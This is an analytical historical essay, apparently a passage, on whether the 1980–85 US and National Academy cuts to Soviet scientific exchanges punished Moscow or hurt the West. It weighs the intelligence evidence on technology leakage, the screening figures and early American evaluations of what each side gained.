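# Whether cutting scientific exchanges punished the Soviet Union or mainly hurt the West

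## What was cut, what continued, and how to judge who was hurt

Between 1980 and 1985 the United States government and the US National Academy of Sciences, a private society of elected scientists that advises the government, cut much of their scientific contact with the Soviet Union. They were protesting the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the physicist Andrei Sakharov's banishment to the closed city of Gorky in January 1980 and, from the end of 1981, martial law in Poland. Sakharov had helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had since become the country's best-known dissident.

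Americans disagreed about the cuts from the start. Supporters held that Soviet visitors had been taking military technology home and that losing the exchanges would hurt the Soviet Union. Opponents replied that the United States was giving up its own access to Soviet science, its influence on behalf of persecuted colleagues, and contacts that might matter in a crisis. The exchanges ran through three main channels with different managers and purposes, and the cuts affected them unevenly, though both camps tended to talk about "exchanges" as one thing.

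### Three channels

Here, a scientific exchange means an arranged visit, joint workshop or joint research project between scientists of two countries. The American and Soviet programme grew out of cultural diplomacy. In January 1958 the two governments signed an agreement on visits in education, culture and technology, and the Soviet side asked for a clause on exchanges between the two national academies of sciences. The academies signed their own agreement in 1959. *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), from the National Research Council, the American academy's research arm, recounts this history and the bargain behind it. Moscow wanted technology, while Washington wanted cultural and informational programmes inside the Soviet Union and often held back approval of technical visits until it got them. The CIA's 1960s article *Scientific and Cultural Exchange* likewise concludes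 that Washington could not have negotiated the cultural programme without the scientific one.

The interacademy exchange, the oldest of the three channels, was small. Leading researchers went for a few weeks at first, but by the late 1960s visits of up to a year were common. In the mid-1970s visits reached 167 person-months a year in each direction, where a person-month is one scientist abroad for one month. The academies had also run 23 joint workshops by 1981. The American aims went well beyond research results. In 1977 an academy panel listed them, including keeping abreast of Soviet science, encouraging scientists who worked under repression, and reducing political tension. Soviet officials pressed to move the programme from basic research towards industrial subjects.

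The International Research and Exchanges Board, or IREX, ran the second channel. The American Council of Learned Societies set it up in 1968 to continue work that a committee of universities had begun in the 1950s, and it exchanged mostly graduate students and young faculty. The typical American participant was a specialist in Soviet politics, history or languages, while many of the Soviet participants came from engineering institutes. Mikhail Tsypkin emphasised this contrast in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (its website lists the paper under James Phillips, but Tsypkin signed the text). The American public had drawn a similar distinction long before. Robert Byrnes, a historian who took part in the programme, reports in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that in a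 Harris poll of December 1963, 69 per cent approved of exchanging young scholars and only 34 per cent approved of exchanging scientists and engineers.

The third channel consisted of 11 intergovernmental agreements of the early 1970s, covering such fields as energy, space, health, agriculture, housing and the oceans. Henry Kissinger promoted them as a centrepiece of détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers. Politics came first and content later: as Graham (1974), in *Aspects of Sharing Science and Technology*, observed, the two governments signed eight agreements at the summits of 1972 and 1973 without giving them specific content. (One of the 11, the general agreement on science and technology, itself had 11 working groups, as Carey, in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, notes, and the two elevens are easy to mix up.)

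The channels differed greatly in size. By Tsypkin's figures, the agreements between government agencies brought nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year to the United States in the late 1970s. IREX and its predecessor brought 1,770 between 1958 and 1983, or about 70 a year. At the start of 1980, the interacademy exchange was sending about 30 people each way. The academy's protest drew a great deal of attention because it concerned Sakharov, but the academy had the smallest of these programmes.

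Philip Handler, the academy's president, told a House of Representatives hearing on 31 January 1980 that American participants were volunteers who chose whether to travel or act as hosts (U.S. Congress, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). Soviet scientists, he said, could travel only with official approval and had to host whomever the authorities told them to. American contact could therefore shrink without anybody in Washington ordering it.

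### The cuts and the return, 1980 to 1985

The US government acted first, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A State Department list of possible penalties ranged from recalling the ambassador to reducing American participation in selected exchanges. On 2 January 1980 the National Security Council decided against a Senate vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The council also held that other arms control talks should proceed, according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*.

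Five days later Washington told Moscow that it was indefinitely postponing three high-level meetings, on agriculture, housing and health. The American embassy also told a Moscow institute that it would not receive a magnetohydrodynamic channel, a large piece of equipment for generating electricity from hot ionised gas. Americans had built it for testing in a Soviet facility. From then on, agencies had to submit every event under the 11 agreements to the State Department, which approved only those that were of specific scientific interest to the United States or had a humanitarian purpose.

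Thomas Pickering, the assistant secretary of state in charge, gave examples of how this worked at the U.S. congressional hearing. Americans did not go to discuss coal mining because they had too little to gain. A Soviet delegation on science policy could not come because a deputy minister was to lead it. Other exchanges went ahead. Soviet experts on the fire resistance of buildings were on their way, a small group on the biological control of pests had recently visited, and six American cancer researchers were preparing to leave for the Soviet Union. Pickering said in his written statement that there was no blanket cancellation, but James Goodby, a State Department colleague on the same panel, said that cooperation had "virtually come to a standstill". Pickering's account is more detailed and probably the better guide to policy, though Goodby may have described how the situation felt.

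The Carter administration deliberately cut only part of the exchanges. Frank Press, the president's science adviser, told the hearing that the administration was targeting activities and events and leaving the agreements in place. Pickering said this was because the framework had taken years to build, and a low level of activity would keep it operating and allow American research grants to continue.

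The academy acted separately, over the treatment of Sakharov. In February 1980 its council voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet academy for six months. Some of the three dissenters apparently wanted something tougher, such as a full year, according to a report that shares a page with Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted until 1985. In its first six months the moratorium stopped four meetings, including a workshop on laser beams at the University of Arizona for 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. The workshop alone would have involved half as many Soviet scientists as came on individual visits in a year, though for days rather than months. The moratorium therefore looks slight in person-months, but it had a considerably larger effect on how many people from the two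 countries met.

The council exempted individual visits, which it left to the conscience of the scientists concerned, and a planned series of talks on arms control and international security, which Handler and the president of the Soviet academy had tentatively agreed on in September 1979. A Soviet party file confirms that these contacts went ahead. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces a secret letter from December 1980 in which the Soviet academy reminded the Communist Party's Central Committee of meetings with the Americans in Moscow that June and in the United States that August. At those meetings, according to the letter, the Americans proposed exchanges of opinion on disarmament.

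The United States made the next cuts in response to martial law in Poland. On 29 December 1981, President Reagan announced that it would not renew exchange agreements that were about to expire, including those on energy and on science and technology, and would review all the others (Reagan Library 1981). Tsypkin writes that the space agreement also lapsed.

Broad cooperation returned in 1985, while Sakharov was still in Gorky. The academy's council decided that year to rebuild a full programme, after considerable internal debate, according to the National Research Council. The governments renewed seven of their agreements, on subjects from housing to atomic energy, before the Geneva summit in November. At the summit, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev concluded a new general agreement on exchanges, which Richmond dates to 21 November. It revived the cultural accord that Washington had let expire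 after the invasion.

### How much of the decline was a sanction

Sources disagree about the academy's part in this. Tsypkin wrote in 1986 that the academy had "cancelled" its federally funded exchange programme in 1980. The National Research Council maintains in a later history that individual exchanges "continued unabated". That history is somewhat suspect, since the academy's own organisation wrote it more than twenty years afterwards and misdated Sakharov's exile to 1979. But documents from 1980 support it on the main point. Handler told Congress in January that the academy would defer joint seminars but let individual visits continue. At the start of February another academy official, W. Murray Todd, told The Harvard Crimson that it was deferring group activities and neither encouraging nor discouraging individual trips. Nature described the council's decision in the same terms in March.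 Tsypkin seems to have mistaken the suspension of workshops for the end of the programme.

"Unabated" goes too far in the other direction. Handler told the same hearing that a scientist with a planned trip had phoned to ask what Handler would do, and that he had said he would not go. Coming from the academy's president, that answer was hardly neutral. Other scientists kept working with Soviet colleagues. Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, continued his decade-long collaboration on gravitational waves with Vladimir Braginsky of Moscow State University because he thought links between individual scientists mattered most when other channels were breaking down. This example comes from *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*, a March 1980 news report in the American Institute of Physics' magazine.

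Visits fell from a mid-1970s peak of 167 person-months each way to 50 in the early 1980s. The National Research Council attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that paid for the programme. Handler testified that the exchange stood at about 100 person-months a year each way in January 1980, before the council had voted on anything. If his round number is comparable with the other two, more than half of the decline came before the moratorium. Budget cuts may well explain the rest too, but refusals by individual Americans and a tougher visa policy were also factors by then, and the published totals do not separate the three.

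Some cooperation under the intergovernmental agreements had ended before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Press told the U.S. Congress hearing that the United States had ended joint work on moving ships through ice after the Soviet side repeatedly refused promised access. It had also dropped work on solar and thermal energy when the Soviet Union failed to supply information on its future energy production. Both decisions arose from disputes about fair dealing within the programme, so counting them as punishment for the invasion would overstate the sanction.

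The right baseline for measuring the effect of the cuts is therefore the level of exchange that would have occurred in the early 1980s if nobody had protested. That level would have been lower than the 1970s peak, and it can't be observed directly.

### Four questions

Whether the cuts punished the Soviet Union or hurt the West is really four questions:

- Did the cuts deny the Soviet Union technology that it could use?
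- Did they impose other costs there, for instance on research, careers or prestige?
- Did they change what the Soviet government did?
- What did they cost the West?

Witnesses in January 1980 were already giving different but compatible answers to these questions. Press told Congress that the harm to Moscow was significant. But when Representative Dante Fascell asked whether cutting off technology might force Soviet leaders to change their political decisions, Press replied that he hoped most scientists were not naive enough to think their contacts could sway the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on Afghanistan or Sakharov. Pickering warned that stopping projects already under way would harm Americans "rather than punishing in any way the Soviet Union".

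Cancelling a visit denied the Soviet Union technology only if the visitor would have learned something useful and could not have got it elsewhere, whether from journals, trade, spies or a laboratory in another Western country. The intelligence record can test the claim that exchanges leaked military technology. If they did, cutting them could have kept some technology from the Soviet Union, but how much would still depend on those other routes.

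A real loss to the Soviet Union might not change its conduct, either. Much of the loss could fall on scientists who had no say over Afghanistan or Sakharov, as opponents of a full break argued in 1980. Leaders may also notice the loss and accept it. Even if Soviet behaviour changed after 1980, that would not show that the cuts caused the change. Byrnes found that in the years to 1975 the number of people exchanged trailed political events by about two years, so exchanges mostly reflected the state of relations rather than driving it. The academy was responding to Sakharov's exile, and the government first to Afghanistan and then to Poland, so success on one issue would be weak evidence of success on the others.

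Western losses need to be judged separately from Soviet ones, because cutting exchanges could hurt both sides at once. A loss to the West would not by itself make the cuts a mistake, if they achieved something that outweighed it. The undelivered magnetohydrodynamics channel shows how both sides could lose. Withholding it kept American hardware out of a Soviet laboratory. But Press testified that experiments at that laboratory had given the United States valuable information for designing its own facilities, and by March the Department of Energy was looking for an American use for $10 million worth of equipment.

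## Intelligence evidence on whether exchanges leaked military technology

Whether the cuts denied the Soviet Union useful technology depends first on how much of it visiting scientists had been taking home. American officials made their case publicly in 1982, two years after the first cuts, citing intelligence reports and naming a handful of visitors. In 1985 the Pentagon added figures from Soviet collection records, which a KGB officer had passed to French intelligence. There is very good evidence of a huge Soviet effort to obtain Western technology, but only weak evidence that exchanges contributed much to it.

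### The accused visitors

In April 1982 the CIA published *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The agency described a national programme that bought, stole and openly collected Western technology, with scientific exchanges as one of its channels. It wrote that Soviet exchange candidates had nearly always proposed research in fields with direct military uses where their country was behind. IREX's programme for graduate students and young faculty received about 50 Soviet proposals a year. In each of the previous two years, American reviewers had found more than a third of them completely unacceptable because of the technology the United States stood to lose.

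The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a secret version from February, was blunter about Soviet motives than the public version. The agency believed that Moscow valued scientific agreements mainly for direct access to technology, and only secondarily for closer political and social ties. But the secret version was more cautious in linking many visitors to classified work at home, using the word "suspect" where the public version states the links as fact.

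Both versions ranked exchanges well behind espionage and illegal trade. Some leaks did not require a Soviet visitor. A defector from an East European intelligence service told the Americans that the service invited US professors to teach at its country's universities to pick out recruits. The defector reported that it seldom had to recruit them, "since they are so talkative".

The most detailed accusations came from Frank Carlucci, deputy secretary of defense, in a letter that the journal Science printed on 8 January 1982. He was answering William Carey, executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. Carey had objected to a Pentagon brochure that portrayed exchanges as harmful to American security. The government's screening committee circulated the two letters as the CIA document *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security*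 (1982).

Carlucci named three Soviet visitors. Tsypkin's 1986 paper, the one listed under Phillips, retold their cases and added where each of them had worked:

- Sergei Gubin spent 1976–77 at the University of Michigan studying fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then detonate it. His professor was a consultant to the US Navy on such weapons.
- Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy, from a shipbuilding institute in Leningrad, visited Michigan in 1979 and 1980. He worked on wing-in-ground craft, which fly extremely low because the air trapped near the surface lets them carry more.
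- Talis Bachman, a psychologist from Tartu in Estonia, went to Vanderbilt University in 1980–81 to study how people and machines interact. American researchers told the Pentagon that this bore directly on head-up displays, which project flight data onto cockpit glass.

Tsypkin cites Carlucci's letter for these cases, so the two accounts are really one piece of evidence.

Gubin's case is the most worrying of the three. Carlucci wrote that Gubin went home to work on fuel-air weapons. Three months later the CIA wrote that a man it didn't name, evidently Gubin, had "almost certainly" done so, which suggests that Carlucci had stated an inference as fact. Neither identified anything Gubin learned in Michigan that later turned up in a weapon. Gubin had also ordered many documents on the subject from the National Technical Information Service, which sold unclassified government research to anyone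 in the world, so refusing him a visa would not have cut off that source.

The other two cases are weaker evidence of leakage, but they bear on how well the controls worked. American officials learned what Rozhdestvenskiy's research paper was about only several months after he had left. After the invasion of Afghanistan, when the cuts were supposedly in force, Bachman attended conferences and saw demonstrations of Pentagon-funded work.

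The fourth scientist Carlucci named, Gyorgy Zimmer, was a Hungarian physicist who often visited American laboratories. According to Carlucci, Zimmer gave the Soviet Union the science behind magnetic bubble memories, which store computer data in tiny magnetised spots. The US government responded early in 1980 by keeping Soviet-bloc scientists out of two conferences, one on bubble memories and one on lasers. In this case Carlucci did allege that knowledge had reached Moscow, but it went through Hungary, so cutting exchanges with the Soviet Union would not have stopped it.

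The letter drew an immediate response. *Curbs Being Urged on Data to Soviet* (Boffey, 1982), a New York Times report, quoted the objection that Carlucci had concentrated on half a dozen bad cases. Frank Press, who had moved from the White House to the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences, told the newspaper that the big leakage was in trade journals and open literature. Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of central intelligence, was pressing for tighter controls on scientific information, but even he said he was worried only about some applied fields, not about any area of basic research.

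### Why personal contact might matter

In a study of how Soviet science served the military, Arthur Alexander of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US government, set out a better argument for leakage than these cases. It doesn't depend on catching anybody. Soviet scientists were strong in theory, but Soviet industry had great trouble turning ideas into products. It lacked know-how, the practical skill people acquire by doing a thing or watching it done.

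Alexander (1982), in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, divided scientific information into four kinds: theory, knowledge of who is doing what in a field, know-how, and equipment. Theory spreads through papers and talks. Know-how, he wrote, "is what does not get into the journals", and passing it on takes personal contact and often hard work on both sides. He cited Soviet attempts to copy American products, from the B-29 bomber in the 1940s to recent integrated circuits, which usually took years. The engineers involved said that copying set Soviet science back by almost as long as it took to master the foreign model, though Alexander noted that they had an interest in saying so. If this is right, a Soviet engineer could gain know-how from a year in an American laboratory that he could not get from journals.

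Tsypkin quoted this passage to show that exchanges were dangerous. He left out Alexander's point, two pages later, that know-how is easier to control than theory. Passing on know-how takes time and an active teacher, so attempts to get it are conspicuous, and the topic often reveals the intended use. Alexander's argument therefore supports scrutinizing long stays in applied fields much more than it supports stopping workshops or short visits.

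The academy's moratorium stopped workshops, where people mostly exchange results and news of the field, but spared individual visits, some of which lasted months. Carlucci complained in his letter that the Soviet academy was still nominating scientists for individual research in topics he considered militarily sensitive. The moratorium was never meant to protect technology, and it is hard to credit it with stopping leaks when it spared the most likely channel for them.

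Tsypkin also argued that American scientific literature was so vast that Soviet officials had trouble telling which lines of work were promising, and that a visitor who worked among Americans could tell them. The same visitor, he added, might help to plan later thefts. He counted IREX participants over the previous decade from ten institutes known for training military engineers. His counts total 36, including 11 from a single Moscow institute. That is a small share of a programme that had brought about 70 Soviet participants a year over its lifetime, but he offered the ten institutes as examples, not as a full count.

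He also maintained that Moscow could send people who had never done military research and never would, because what they learned would still help military technology in general. This may well be true, but it makes the charge almost impossible to refute, because any visitor counts as evidence of danger, with or without a military background.

Alexander had firmer evidence that civilian scientists mattered to the Soviet military. Counts based on émigré scientists' accounts suggested that almost half of the Soviet academy's research institutes had done military research, and that this work had grown severalfold since the 1960s. He concluded that contacts with the West had become more likely to be useful to the Soviet armed forces. Still, the defence ministries' own research was about ten times as large as the civilian contribution, and weapons designers avoided untried technology. Civilian scientists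 mostly helped before formal development of a weapon began. Anything a visitor learned in Michigan would probably have taken many years to affect a weapon, and by then its origin would have been very hard to trace.

### How Soviet ministries ordered Western technology

The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian), made up mainly of the heads of the defence manufacturing ministries, coordinated all weapons development. It also ran the national programme for acquiring Western military technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes this programme in detail.

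Requests usually came from design bureaus in 12 industries, each asking for a particular Western document or device. The VPK turned approved requests into collection orders, known as requirements, each with a priority and often a budget. Some orders named the firm or even the person that had the item. The VPK then assigned each order to one or more collectors, including the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio industry's ministry wanted technical documentation on several models of IBM's 370 computer. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the source.

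By the early 1980s the VPK was issuing 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed orders a year, and its collectors met about a third of them each year. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, which the Pentagon valued at roughly $1.4 billion. The ministries that received the material reported how useful it had been, and the VPK compiled their assessments into an annual report for the Soviet leadership.

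The State Committee for Science and Technology, or GKNT, arranged scientific agreements with Western governments and was a principal manager of exchanges on the Soviet side. It was also one of the VPK's collectors and the central processor of what the other collectors brought in. The CIA believed that when the GKNT could not get a technology openly, it asked the intelligence services to get it covertly. The GKNT's part in both exchanges and collection gave Americans good reason to suspect the exchanges.

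Much of this detail came from a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 he handed over documents on the plans, organisation and financing of Soviet technology collection. Until then Western governments had mostly seen individual thefts and smuggling cases, and could not tell how typical they were. The Farewell papers showed how the Soviet authorities assessed the programme.

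A later panel of American experts warned in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) that such records should be read with some care. Officials who report on their own programme have a motive to inflate its success. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings, though it thought these particular estimates were on the low side. The division of credit between collecting agencies may be more reliable than the rouble figures, because each agency would presumably have resisted a rival's claim to its work.

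### What the 5 per cent includes

The VPK's collectors fully met more than 3,500 orders between 1976 and 1980. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet and East European intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the orders met, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade for about 15 per cent. Three bodies that the Pentagon called "overt and academic-related collectors" accounted for about 20 per cent. They were the Soviet Academy of Sciences, GKNT and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations. (The shares overlap, because several agencies sometimes helped to meet one order.)

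However, the intelligence services supplied about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant to their military research, and the three overt collectors supplied about 5 per cent.

In absolute terms, that is very little. Soviet officials rated 5 to 10 per cent of the 3,500 orders as most significant, or between 175 and 350. Five per cent of those is about 9 to 18 items over five years, from the entire world. By the same rough arithmetic, the three bodies contributed to about 700 of the orders met. They evidently collected much material that their customers found useful but not vital.

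Even 5 per cent probably overstates what American exchanges supplied. The figure is worldwide, and only about 60 per cent of the most significant acquisitions were of American origin, some of them collected in other countries. It also covers everything the three bodies did, at business meetings and conferences as well as on exchanges. Some of what they obtained was hardware that a visiting scholar probably could not have brought home. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credits them with a powerful acoustic vibrator for sonar work, and with a share in acquiring a high-accuracy measuring machine that several Soviet industries copied.

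Tsypkin missed this distinction when he wrote that the Soviet Union had obtained information on composite materials for missiles, sonar and lasers "in the course of scientific exchanges with the U.S." The Pentagon passage he cites describes what the three overt collectors acquired worldwide, and it does not say that any of it came from an exchange.

Other evidence suggests that 5 per cent is too low. The KGB's scientific branch had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, and some of these posed as members of scientific or academic exchanges. What they collected would presumably be counted as the KGB's, within the 90 per cent. The GRU seems to have used this cover less. Soviet intelligence also enlisted many genuine scientists and used visits to look for Americans to recruit.

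Conferences raise a similar difficulty because the 5 per cent figure leaves them out. Attending an international conference differs from taking part in an arranged exchange, but it is still scientific contact. The VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences around the world as likely sources, and Soviet officials estimated that a few of them, on radar, integrated optics and similar subjects, had saved about 100 man-years of work. The Pentagon attributes the useful results it lists from these conferences to the KGB and GRU.

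The VPK's records would also leave out more diffuse benefits. If a scientist came home with a better sense of which research was worth pursuing, no ministry would have recorded it as a filled order. GKNT had a separate list of requests for American universities, mainly for fundamental research that could serve civilian or military ends.

These omissions would have to be enormous for exchanges to be a leading source of military technology. Officers posing as exchange scientists would have to have collected a large part of the intelligence services' 90 per cent, and nothing in the Pentagon's account suggests that they did. It gives much more prominence to embassy and trade posts as cover. The five successful spying operations in its table all relied on Westerners with access to military secrets. One was William Bell, an American radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, who sold more than 20 classified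 reports to Polish intelligence for about $110,000.

The VPK's orders also weaken the know-how argument somewhat. Most of its technology requests appear to have been for hardware alone, which Soviet ministries wanted to copy or use directly. Their engineers may still have needed practical instruction more than another machine, as Alexander believed.

The Pentagon tried to connect specific visitors with military needs. For several leading American universities, it compared the number of military research needs that the VPK had identified there with the number of Soviet-bloc visitors whose backgrounds matched those fields. It found a rough correlation but conceded that there was little data to show that specific scientists had orders to collect information for military projects. Ambitious scientists and weapons designers were surely both drawn to the best laboratories, which would also produce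 such a correlation.

### The Corson panel's search for damage

In 1982, the National Academy of Sciences and its sister bodies for engineering and medicine set up a panel that looked directly for evidence of harm. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, led it. The panel's full findings are in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

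The whole panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new interagency committee on technology transfer, the passing of technical knowledge or equipment from one country to another. Six members with the highest clearances then met with intelligence officials two more times and set the agenda for those meetings. One of the six was James Killian, President Eisenhower's former science adviser. Their unclassified *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) describes what they learned.

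The panel broke a damaging transfer into four steps. A foreign power tries to get the information, it obtains it, its engineers absorb it, and its armed forces become stronger as a result. American intelligence agencies knew a lot about the attempts and had documented some serious losses, none of which involved open scientific communication. They knew little about absorption and had only fragmentary evidence on military effects. The panel observed that the strongest evidence was the least relevant to its main questions.

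It used the same four kinds of information as Alexander's study, which it had commissioned. Intelligence officials worried most about know-how, which a visitor could pick up as a kind of apprentice during a long stay on an active research project.

The panel's discussions with all the US intelligence agencies "failed to reveal specific evidence of damage to U.S. national security" from American academic sources. The agencies did have cases of visitors who abused their status by studying subjects outside their agreed field, spending suspiciously long in libraries or trying to evade travel restrictions. In one or two incidents, a visitor had clearly broken the law. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

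Some of the suspicions were flimsy. Deutch and colleagues noted that certain intelligence officers found it suspicious when researchers used the library heavily or were not totally dedicated to the agreed project, and that most American researchers would fail the same test. They were equally critical of American scientists who ignored security altogether, or who did not file reports on Soviet visitors even when a government contract required it.

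The panel's sponsors were scientific academies with a stake in open communication, but its witnesses were intelligence agencies, some of whose leaders wanted tighter controls and would have had good reason to present a damaging case if they had one. Deutch and colleagues noted that these agencies had given priority to larger leaks and had not concentrated on open communication, except for visitors from communist countries, whom an interagency committee had been watching for many years. The negative finding is therefore more reliable for exchange visitors than for journals or conferences.

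The panel called the evidence for its finding incomplete, anecdotal, and open to varying interpretations. The interagency committee on technology transfer had received its assignment only in late 1981. The six cleared members compared their task to finding a needle in a haystack, since tracing any loss to a particular piece of military hardware would be extremely difficult.

One acquisition that the Pentagon listed in 1985, bubble-memory technology, fits the panel's conclusion less well. The Pentagon says the technology went into on-board memories for tactical missiles, and Carlucci accused Zimmer of passing it on after his visits to American laboratories. The Pentagon gives the collector only as "others", so the information may have come from someone else. If it did come from Zimmer, scientific contact would have contributed to a weapon, although through a Hungarian visitor rather than a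 Soviet one.

In other respects the Soviet figures support the panel. Inman had told the Senate in May 1982 that intelligence services acquired about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology, and that only a small percentage came from scientific and student exchanges. The Farewell papers give roughly comparable figures of 60 to 70 per cent for intelligence services and about 5 per cent for exchanges. This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because Inman may have been drawing on the same papers, which had been in Western hands for a year.

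The intelligence agencies also told the panel that Soviet interest in universities was growing, because Moscow wanted new technologies at an earlier stage and American universities were moving into manufacturing processes. They expected tighter controls on other sources to push collectors towards campuses. The Pentagon later reported that the number of American academic centres on Soviet collection lists had risen from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and early 1980s. The panel did not think that growing Soviet interest necessarily meant greater harm. It reasoned that basic research would benefit the Soviet military only in the long run, by which time it would probably be available from other countries.

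In keeping with that view, the panel proposed leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from science to application. It had to have direct military uses or involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to guard it equally well. The National Academies wrote in the panel's summary that only a small "gray area" of research would need restrictions short of secrecy.

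### How many visits the screeners worried about

The American government had been checking proposed exchanges since the 1950s. According to the CIA's *Informal History*, the intelligence agencies set up a standing committee to advise the State Department on them. A CIA record shows that the committee's early reviews included an estimate of a proposed exchange's "net intelligence advantage". Estimating the net advantage made sense because American participants also brought back useful intelligence. By the 1960s, according to a CIA article from that decade, the committee combined several agencies' views into a single estimate, and the State Department made the final decision.

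The committee, by then called COMEX, told the Corson panel's cleared members that it formally reviewed only about 7 per cent of the programmes it screened, because it judged that the others posed no significant problem. It reported finding significant technology transfer problems in about a third of the programmes it formally reviewed, and "some" concerns in perhaps another half.

For every 1,000 programmes, COMEX would pass 930 without a formal review and examine the other 70. It would see a significant problem in about 23 of those 70 and lesser concerns in about 35. Most often it suggested a change to the programme or itinerary, and the exchange went ahead.

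Carlucci's letter is much more alarming. He reported that each year American reviewers recommended refusing or significantly changing at least half of the Soviet proposals for IREX's young scholars programme. Of 25 scientists the Soviet side nominated for the interacademy exchange in 1980, 11 had proposed topics that carried a significant risk of losing critical technology, a rate of 44 per cent compared with COMEX's 2.3 per cent.

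The figures differ mostly because COMEX's percentages cover everything it screened, while Carlucci chose two small programmes to which Moscow sent mainly scientists and engineers. A third of 50 IREX proposals is about 17, and adding the 11 academy nominees gives 28 serious cases a year. COMEX would reach the same number if it screened about 1,200 programmes annually, which is quite possible, since several thousand Soviet visitors arrived each year under some kind of exchange arrangement.

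Both sets of figures cover risks that reviewers foresaw, and neither shows that anything leaked. But they suggest that the dangerous proposals were few enough for officials to handle one by one. An across-the-board cut would have stopped more than 40 harmless programmes for each one that seriously worried the screeners.

Screening may also help explain why the Corson panel found so little damage. Deutch and colleagues thought it had helped limit losses. The record of the 1970s covers exchanges that the government had checked, if sometimes badly, so it cannot show that unchecked exchanges would have been equally harmless. COMEX had little control over privately sponsored visits, which were increasing, and East Europeans could travel around the United States without restrictions. Rozhdestvenskiy's case shows that a visitor in an official programme could also get past the screeners.

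### Did the Soviet Union catch up?

A second National Academies panel, led by the retired Air Force general Lew Allen, reported on export controls in 1987. It had access to intelligence, including the Farewell material, but it covered technology losses in general and said little about exchanges. It concluded that espionage was the most important channel for these losses, followed by diversion (the illegal shipment of controlled but unclassified goods to the Soviet bloc) and then the acquisition of uncontrolled technology.

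The National Academies panel also judged that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) and did not appear to be closing the gap. Copying was often a poor way to catch up. Reproducing a dense computer chip, for example, requires the factories and processes behind it, which are much harder to see than the chip itself. By the time Soviet engineers had mastered a Western design, the West had usually developed a newer one. The panel thought that relying on Western designs might even have kept the Soviet Union behind, particularly in computing.

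However, it said that a few pieces of key manufacturing equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, could give the Soviet Union substantial help. It also said that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones, despite the general lag, because Moscow gave its armed forces priority for resources.

The Department of Defense had commissioned a study of how much money Western technology saved Soviet researchers and how much extra the West had to spend in response. The panel and the outside experts it consulted found both the method and the conclusions "unconvincing". The panel added that intelligence analysts could only rarely say with relative certainty that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development.

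This evidence is in some tension with the Pentagon's 1985 claim that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The estimates of the gap are fairly easy to reconcile, because the Pentagon was describing one industry to which Moscow had given special priority, while the Allen panel was averaging over many. The Pentagon and the panel disagree more about the trend, but the Pentagon qualified its own claim. It warned that Western chips were becoming so complex that copying them would take much longer, and that the gap in microelectronics might widen again.

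Even if the Pentagon was right about the narrowing, it did not attribute the change to scientific exchanges. It attributed it mainly to manufacturing equipment. The Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces since the early 1970s, many of them illegally. The Pentagon said intelligence officers, foreign trade officials and Western middlemen ran that trade.

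## What American evaluations found the United States gained and lost

Even exchanges that leaked almost nothing could do little for the United States if Americans learned little from them. Between 1975 and 1986, auditors, scientists and officials tried several times to work out what Americans had gained. Most thought that Soviet participants had learned more science than the Americans had. They also found that Americans had done well in a few fields and had learned a great deal about the Soviet Union, a closed country. Most of the evidence came from people who ran or joined the programmes, so it is weaker than the number of evaluations suggests. The Task Force on Soviet-American Scholarly and Cultural Exchanges (1976), a Twentieth Century Fund group, complained that nobody had produced a thorough independent appraisal in almost twenty years of exchanges.

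### A slow start under the government agreements

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, came closest to an independent evaluation. In January 1975 it reported on the early progress of three of the 1972 agreements, on science and technology, the environment, and space. Its staff read minutes and trip reports and interviewed the Americans in charge of the joint projects, some of whom estimated which side would gain more.

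Under the science and technology agreement, coordinators who knew something about Soviet work in their field expected four projects to benefit both sides and four others to favour the Soviet Union, two of them heavily. Of the chairmen of two further areas, one expected mutual gain and the other a Soviet advantage. Of the 11 environmental chairmen, six thought the exchange of technology would end up favouring the Soviet Union, and five thought both countries could benefit. In total, there were 11 forecasts of a Soviet advantage, 10 of mutual gain and none of an American advantage.

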